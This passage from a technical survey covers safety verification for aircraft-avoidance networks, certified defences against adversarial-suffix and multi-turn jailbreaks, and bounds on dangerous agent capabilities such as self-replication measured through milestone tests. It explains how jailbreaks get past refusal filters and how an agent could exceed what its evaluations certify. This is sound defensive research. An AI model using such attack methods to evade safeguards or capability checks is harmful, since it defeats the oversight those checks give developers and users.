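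Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In the equal-altitude simulations, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. The encounters were uniformly random, so these numbers don't estimate the risk in real air traffic.

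An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million encounters that were more realistic, with sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders. The estimated probability of a near collision was about one in 10,000. Such evaluations usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions but causes a few new ones scores well. The backward search can find the collisions that the system causes.

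### Searching forwards

Forward reachability starts from the possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the aircraft can reach. If the set never touches the collision zone, the system is safe. Clavière and colleagues applied this to the five networks for aircraft at equal altitude. In each one-second step, their verifier does the following:

1. Enclose all positions and headings that the aircraft can reach during this second in boxes. The method covers every instant, so a brief approach between two checks can't escape it.
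2. Propagate the box of states at the start of the second through the network to get limits on the five scores.
3. Make one copy of the box at the end of the second for every advisory that could have the lowest score, and continue from each copy.

The boxes become less accurate with every step, because a turn of the aircraft widens them just as a rotation widens the intervals for a recurrent network. A larger box is more likely to contain states with different advisories. When it does, the verifier adds another branch and follows turns that the network would never advise, which lead to more states.

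With five advisories, one box could become 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion, after 20 steps. Clavière and colleagues avoid this by keeping at most five boxes, one for each advisory. When there are more, the verifier merges nearby boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box that contains them. Suppose the ownship has passed to the left of the intruder in one box and to the right in another, and both boxes now have the advisory "clear of conflict". The merged box also contains the space between them, including the intruder, so the proof fails even though no flight enters that space.

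For this reason, the experiment covered a much smaller problem than the backward search. The ownship flew at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, they started 8,000 feet apart, and the analysis covered 20 seconds of flight. Clavière and colleagues divided the initial states into 198,764 boxes. If the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller ones, and they split those at most once more. After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, they had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. When the intruder came from the left or right, the share was only around 75%.

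The remaining 9.7% may be safe or unsafe, since a failed proof doesn't show that a collision would occur. The successful proofs apply to the networks themselves, without rounding. Clavière and colleagues suggest using these proofs during flight, with a monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

Bak and Tran compare their backward search with an earlier forward analysis of a similar, simpler system. At one fixed pair of speeds, the earlier analysis took 227 processor hours, while the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger networks safe in about a minute on 128 virtual processors. However, the earlier analysis can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and a pilot's delay, which the backward search leaves out.

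### What tools could prove in 2026

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. In 2026, four tools took part, with 12 benchmark systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include these results for CORA, a tool that computes forward reachable sets:

| Task | Period covered | Result | Computing time |
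|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor reaches a set altitude | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training on sets of states | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 s | Proved for a reduced set of starts | 227 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

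Training greatly affected how long it took to verify the two robot controllers. The second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and its proof took less than one hundredth of the time. For the cart, CORA needed the starting range reduced to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which left about 2.6% of the volume. In the docking task, the simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set grew too large to be useful.

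The competition also has an aircraft benchmark, which uses VerticalCAS rather than ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS uses nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, to advise the ownship to climb or descend. The ownship starts between 129 and 133 feet above the intruder, descending at one of four speeds, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted acceleration range, CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found violations in the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration in that range, only the slowest descent was safe. CORA took about a fifth of a second or less to produce each result.

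No advisory could have prevented some of these violations, so they don't show a fault in the networks. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft descending at the maximum speed of 28.5 feet per second comes within 100 feet of the intruder after two seconds, even with the strongest permitted pull-up.

These proofs are useful, but they cover short periods and mostly narrow ranges of starting states. The full ACAS Xu problem includes every direction of approach, nearly all combinations of speeds, and flights of more than two and a half minutes.

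### The model of the world

A closed-loop proof depends on its description of everything outside the network. A reachability proof can rule out a failure completely if the aircraft and the intruder behave as its equations describe. The reward certificates for game-playing agents need no equations for the environment, but they can't give that guarantee.

Assumptions that favour the system, such as an intruder that flies straight, make a counterexample more convincing but a proof weaker. Real intruders sometimes fly straight, so a system that fails to avoid one that does has a fault. A proof for straight-flying intruders doesn't cover one that turns. But the model can't allow every manoeuvre, because, as Bak and Tran note, an intruder that is faster than the ownship and tries to hit it can make the system unsafe. A useful proof therefore needs a limit on how sharply the intruder may turn or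 accelerate, much as a robustness certificate needs a limit on the perturbation.

If every sensor reading could be wrong by up to ε, the backward search would have to keep a state whenever some reading within ε of it produced the required advisory. This would add many branches near the boundaries between advisories, but none where a per-input certificate shows that the advisory can't change within ε. The certificate would leave the closed-loop proof with fewer flights to check, though it wouldn't show that the advisory is safe.

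## Language models in conversations and multi-step tasks

A language model generates text one token at a time. In a chat, it processes the whole conversation so far before each reply, so its answers become part of its next input. An aircraft's turns also change its controller's next input, but there are equations for how an aircraft moves and none for what a user will write. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway.

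### A certificate for one prompt

Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, to a harmful request. One automated attack of this kind succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 with strings of only 20 tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against such additions with a filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Their procedure is called erase-and-check:

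1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Treat the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the procedure flags the altered prompt too. The proof holds for any filter and requires no noise or bounds on the network.

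Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without an attack. On a standard collection of harmful requests, this lower bound was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. These figures are the same for every d, whereas certified accuracy for images falls as the radius grows.

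A larger d takes more computation and causes more false alarms, because each extra version of a safe prompt is another chance for the filter to flag it by mistake. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The number of versions depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column is for a received prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20.

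| Permitted additions | Growth for a prompt of n tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | About 1,800 |
| Separate tokens anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

Checking a random 30% of the versions was enough to detect more than 90% of the prompts from one known attack, but this shortcut has no proof. The certificate covers only additions, because if the attacker replaces a word of the request, erasing the new word doesn't restore the old one. Random deletion, as used for program files, also covers replacements and deletions.

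### Harm spread over several messages

Erase-and-check starts from a request that the filter would flag in its clean form, but a harmful conversation may contain no such request. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this case by three conditions: the session as a whole violates a policy, every turn scores below the alarm threshold when judged alone, and a score that takes earlier turns into account exceeds its threshold. A user might split a forbidden request into individually harmless questions, or change the subject gradually.

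A system could run erase-and-check on the whole transcript, joined into one long prompt. But the filter would have to detect the harm in the clean transcript, and the certificate would cover at most d added tokens. With d = 20, a single irrelevant message of 50 tokens would exceed that limit, and the chatbot's reply would add more text.

Filters for whole conversations are also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Mishra and colleagues found that the moderation model Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when the conversations were artificially generated. On conversations written by people, it ranked the harmful one above the harmless one in only about 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A certificate built on that filter would have the same weakness.

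Good results on single prompts don't guarantee a low risk in conversations either. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can have the same training loss on a fixed set of single prompts even though one never gives an unsafe reply in a T-turn conversation and the other gives one at every turn. The paper also proves a lower bound on the risk. If the chance of an unsafe reply is at least 5% at each turn until the first failure, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is at least 92%.

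To connect the two settings, they need assumptions about how training on single requests transfers to conversations. Let B measure the risk that the original model would have at the points an attack visits. Suppose training covers a share c of this risk and reduces it on the training requests by a factor of e^(−g), and the transfer to conversations can lose a factor of up to e^(2s). The expected number of unsafe turns is then at most

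[1 − c(1 − e^(2s − g))]B + L,

where L is any new risk at the points that training didn't cover. For c = 0.8, g = 3, s = 0.5 and L = 0, the limit is 31% of B. Li and colleagues use this result to motivate a training method, which lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 52.81% with previous methods to 28.98%. The bound isn't a worst-case certificate, because its quantities depend on which attack someone runs.

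### Safety over k turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define a guarantee for the conversation itself. They adapt the state-adversarial decision process from work on game-playing agents. The state is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the dialogue so far, and each state is either safe or unsafe. The k-turn certified robustness is

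ρₖ = the lowest probability, over all permitted adversaries, that the state is safe after every one of the k turns.

The adversary sees the current state before choosing the next message, so the definition covers an adaptive attacker. A conversation counts as a failure if any reply in it is unsafe.

The simplest lower bound uses the worst single turn. Let p be the lowest probability of remaining safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all permitted messages. Whatever has happened so far, the next turn is safe with probability at least p if the conversation has been safe until then. Multiplying over the turns gives

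ρₖ ≥ pᵏ.

For p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. It stays at or above 0.9 only for the first two turns. To keep it at 0.9 over 50 turns, p would have to be about 0.998.

This multiplication is valid even if turns are not independent, because p holds in every safe state, including those an attacker has prepared. An average safety rate over ordinary conversations would not justify it.

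Liu and colleagues also prove that no better bound holds for all systems. In their example, the next state is safe with probability p, regardless of what the user writes or what was said before. The chance of staying safe for k turns is then exactly pᵏ. A better bound must rely on a property that this system lacks, and the paper proposes two such properties.

### Modes and persistence

The first proposal divides the safe states into modes, which are regions of similar conversations. Each mode has a staying probability, the worst-case chance that the next state is safe and still in the same mode. Each possible change of mode has a transition probability, the worst-case chance that the next state is safe when a message leads from one mode to the other. The bound multiplies the staying probabilities for turns within a mode by the transition probabilities for changes of mode, using the worst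 possible route through the modes. If the modes overlap, it also divides by the largest number of modes that share a state.

In the paper's example, a conversation has 20 turns and changes mode three times. With a staying probability of 0.98 and a transition probability of 0.7, the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. The simple bound with p = 0.9 gives 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

The second proposal, safety persistence, uses the margin, which is the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has this property if, from every safe state and against every permitted adversary, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin with probability at least β. With α = 0.2, five successful turns leave at least 32% of the original margin. Repeating the argument for each turn gives

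ρₖ ≥ βᵏ.

The paper calls this an improvement whenever β exceeds p. It also gives a simpler bound, 1 − k(1 − β), for estimating how long a conversation can safely last. With β = 0.98 and a target of 0.9, this bound allows five turns, while the simple bound with p = 0.9 allows one.

### Whether the improvements hold

The following objection is based on a reading of Liu and colleagues' definitions, and they don't raise it themselves. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and to retain enough margin, whereas p requires only that it be safe, so persistence can never be more likely than safety alone. If some message in some state leaves the conversation safe with probability 0.9, the probability that it leaves the conversation both safe and with enough margin is at most 0.9. Since β has to hold for every state and message, it can't exceed p.

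The condition β > p can therefore never hold, and βᵏ is at most pᵏ. In the example with β = 0.98, p must also be at least 0.98, so the simple bound allows five turns too. A test on simulated data has the same problem, because its bound is more than 21 times the simple one after 100 turns only when β = 0.98 is compared with a per-turn safety of 0.95.

Any proof of a value for β also proves that p is at least as large, and so improves the simple bound too. Persistence therefore would not help in practice even if β were easier to bound directly than p. The paper derives β from limits on how strongly messages and replies can move the state, and acknowledges that this gives β = 0 in many practical settings.

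The numbers in the mode example are also inconsistent, because p can't be 0.9 whichever messages the staying probability covers. If it covers all permitted messages, every turn is safe with probability at least 0.98, so p is at least 0.98 and the simple bound is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, well above the 0.24 from modes. If it leaves out the messages that change the mode, those messages are safe with a worst-case probability of 0.7, so p is at most 0.7. The bound of 0.24 then depends on the limit of three changes. If the modes allow a change at every turn, an attacker who benefits from changing modes could make one each time, which lowers the bound to 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.001.

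Modes can still be useful when the system cannot reach its weakest states. If one type of conversation is much less safe than the others but no permitted message leads to it from the starting state, a bound based on modes can ignore that type, while p includes it.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments cover six models released in 2023 and 2024, all several generations old by late 2026. The adversary may change up to five characters in each message. The table gives percentages. "Simple" is pᵏ, and "combined" is the paper's strongest bound, which uses both modes and persistence. "Observed" is the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe when the messages moved step by step from a harmless topic to a harmful request.

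| Model | 5 turns: simple | 5 turns: combined | 5 turns: observed | 10 turns: simple | 10 turns: combined | 10 turns: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 29 | 36 | 55 | 8 | 13 | 38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 22 | 28 | 46 | 5 | 8 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33 | 40 | 62 | 11 | 18 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35 | 44 | 65 | 12 | 22 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 55 | 78 | 20 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 42 | 51 | 74 | 18 | 28 | 58 |

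The combined bound also falls exponentially with the number of turns. For LLaMA-2, it is equivalent to a safety probability of about 0.82 per turn instead of 0.78, and it guarantees only a 2% probability of safety over 20 turns. Allowing seven character changes instead of five lowers the five-turn bound from 36% to 24%.

These improvements conflict with the paper's formula. The combined bound starts from βᵏ and divides the staying probability by β for every turn within a mode. Those factors cancel, leaving one additional β for each change of mode, so the combined bound cannot exceed the bound from modes alone when both use the same inputs. Yet for LLaMA-2 after five turns, the paper reports 36% for the combination and 34% for modes alone.

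The reported values for LLaMA-2, β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, also contradict the definitions. Sampling error can explain a gap this small, because Liu and colleagues estimate β from only 100 responses per mode. The standard error is about four percentage points before they lower the estimate to allow for this uncertainty.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires the worst case over all states in a mode and all permitted messages, while the experiments estimate an average. They generate 100 randomly altered prompts per mode and use the share of safe responses, but an attacker would look for the most harmful alteration. Randomized smoothing can turn an average into a worst-case guarantee, but only for systems that add the noise or take the vote themselves. These chatbots answer the message as received, so that guarantee does not apply to them.

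The modes also do not cover all safe states, although the theorem requires them to. Liu and colleagues group the embeddings of 500 harmless conversations into clusters and set each cluster's radius to include 90% of its members, so some harmless conversations lie outside every mode. They acknowledge that the modes may also miss the states that an attack would reach.

The observed safety rates were above the bounds in every test, but the tests used fixed scripts that don't respond to the model's answers. The paper reports that the adaptive attack that inspired these scripts succeeded almost every time within ten turns against commercial models. This doesn't refute the bounds, because an attacker who writes entirely new messages is far outside the five-character limit. But the 32% for GPT-4o after ten turns therefore offers no protection against the attacks that motivate the research.

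### Sampling whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, specify a probability distribution over conversations and bound the chance that a randomly drawn one contains a catastrophic answer. They do this rather than analyze the worst case because, they argue, every language model produces a catastrophic answer somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, so proving that such a conversation exists doesn't help anyone compare models.

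Their method starts from a fixed set of questions and connects those with similar meanings to form a graph. It can then draw a conversation in several ways:

- Choose each question at random, without using the connections.
- Follow a path of connected questions, with the option of requiring the last one to be close to a harmful goal.
- Choose the next question according to the model's last response. If the model answered, the draw favours neighbours closer to the harmful goal. If it refused, the draw favours neighbours further away.

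In the adaptive version, suppose the weights are 3 and 1, and the current question has one neighbour that is more harmful and one that is less harmful. The next question is the more harmful neighbour with probability 75% after an answer and 25% after a refusal.

A second model judges whether each sampled conversation contains a catastrophic response. These judgments are independent yes-or-no outcomes, so a standard confidence interval can be calculated from them. For example, if about 300 conversations contain no catastrophic response, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1% per conversation.

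Each sample is a complete conversation, so its outcome already reflects the accumulated context and the model's reactions. The method therefore doesn't have to multiply together separate guarantees for each turn. Policy smoothing for game-playing agents also measures success over whole episodes, but it then proves a limit on how far an adversary can lower that success, which Wang and colleagues do not do.

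The strongest results therefore show danger rather than safety. For the worst model and distribution, the certified lower bound on the risk was 70%. Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier had the lowest. Harmless questions in between made refusals less likely, and earlier turns sometimes supplied context that made a harmful request clearer.

A low average risk can still leave many harmful sequences. With 100 questions and five turns, there are 10 billion possible sequences if questions may repeat. If all are equally likely, a lower bound of 40% means that at least 4 billion of them lead to a catastrophic answer. Even an upper bound of 1% would allow up to 100 million, and an attacker needs only one. The guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy and doesn't cover questions outside the set.

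*Lumos* (2025), a framework for specifying and certifying properties of language models, includes similar tests. The adaptive version uses three-turn conversations and a hand-made graph of seven questions, so it covers far fewer possible conversations than a real user could have.

### Agents that may try repeatedly

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps, such as setting up a copy of itself on a server. Developers testing whether an agent could complete a dangerous task may never see it succeed from start to finish. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing the task into milestones. Testers prepare the state at the start of each milestone, let the agent try several times from there, and record whether it reaches the next one.

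In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what follows if all of these tests fail, a record they call a clean sheet. In deployment, the agent may have many attempts, and the relevant risk is that it completes the whole task at least once. The budget B counts attempts at single milestones, so one run through four milestones uses four attempts.

The risk depends on what a failed attempt erases. Let each of k milestones succeed with probability p.

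- If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. That run can end at almost any of the B attempts, and each possible run succeeds with probability pᵏ. The risk is therefore about Bpᵏ.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has reached, the k successes can occur at any of the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so the risk is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

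These approximations hold when the risk is small and, in the second case, when Bp is also small. A task may also have checkpoints, so a failure erases only the progress since the last one. The table gives upper bounds for four milestones, with p = 0.001 and 100 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Possible patterns of success | Bound on the risk of completion |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 97 | About 1 in 10 billion |
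| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | 4,753 | About 1 in 210 million |
| Only the attempt itself | 3,921,225 | About 1 in 255,000 |

### What forty failures permit

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to results from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided tests at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. They ask how many attempts the agent can have while its risk of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

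The calculation first finds which success probabilities are compatible with forty failures. If each milestone has success probability p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is 2.5% at p = 0.088, so any larger common value is ruled out at this confidence level. If the four probabilities may differ, the chance of passing all four milestones in one run is still highest when they are equal.

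| After a failed attempt | Attempts certified | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts again | 169 | Formula |
| The agent starts again | 185 | Computer search over all compatible probabilities |
| The agent keeps its progress | 10 | Exact calculation |

For the first row, the bound is (169 − 3) × 0.088⁴, just under 1%. The search reaches 185 because it accounts for failed runs that use up several attempts.

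Using the wrong row would be a serious mistake. If the agent really succeeds at each milestone with probability 0.088 and keeps its progress, it completes the task less than 1% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99.9% of the time with 169.

The reset rule also determines how many tests are needed. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, again with four milestones and 97.5% confidence, testers need about 1,200 failed tests if the agent starts over after each failure and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Certifying the same risk over ten times as many attempts takes about 1.8 times as many tests if the agent starts over and 10 times as many if it keeps its progress.

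With checkpoints, the tests should focus on the stretches that the agent will probably not complete. If p is 0.01, a stretch of one milestone takes about 100 attempts and a stretch of three takes about a million. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the short stretch, so evidence about it contributes almost nothing. The best plan divides nearly all tests equally among the three milestones of the long stretch.

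### Limits that must hold after every history

The proof allows the deployed agent to adapt, remember earlier attempts and receive help from a user. However, it requires that after every possible history, not just on average over histories, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the success probability in the tests.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a hidden variable. Suppose the agent has found a password that is valid in 1% of campaigns, and its validity is fixed at the start of each campaign. Every attempt succeeds if the password is valid and fails otherwise. If each test starts a fresh campaign, the measured success probability is 1% at each of two milestones. Multiplying the two probabilities suggests that an agent with two attempts, which keeps its progress, completes the task with probability 0.01%. The real probability is 1%, because after one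 success the next is certain.

The same dependence would undermine the analysis of the forty failures. If the milestones shared a hidden variable, a success rate of 8.8% at each one would still be compatible with the record. But a run through all four would succeed 8.8% of the time, rather than the 0.006% expected if the attempts were independent.

Liu and colleagues' simple bound avoids this problem in theory because p is the lowest safety probability across all safe states, whatever led to them. In both results, multiplying probabilities is valid because the limits apply after every history. Testing can't establish such a limit directly, since nobody can test every history.

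The link between the tests and deployment therefore remains an assumption, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The tests start from states that people prepared. An agent that reaches the same milestone by itself may have useful files, notes or knowledge that the prepared state lacks. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

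The reset rule needs similar care. Restarting a server may erase the agent's files, but if the agent remembers why its last attempt failed, its next attempt may be more likely to succeed than any test from a prepared state. The certificate then no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the agent finds a route that skips a milestone, because the proof covers only the routes its designers listed.
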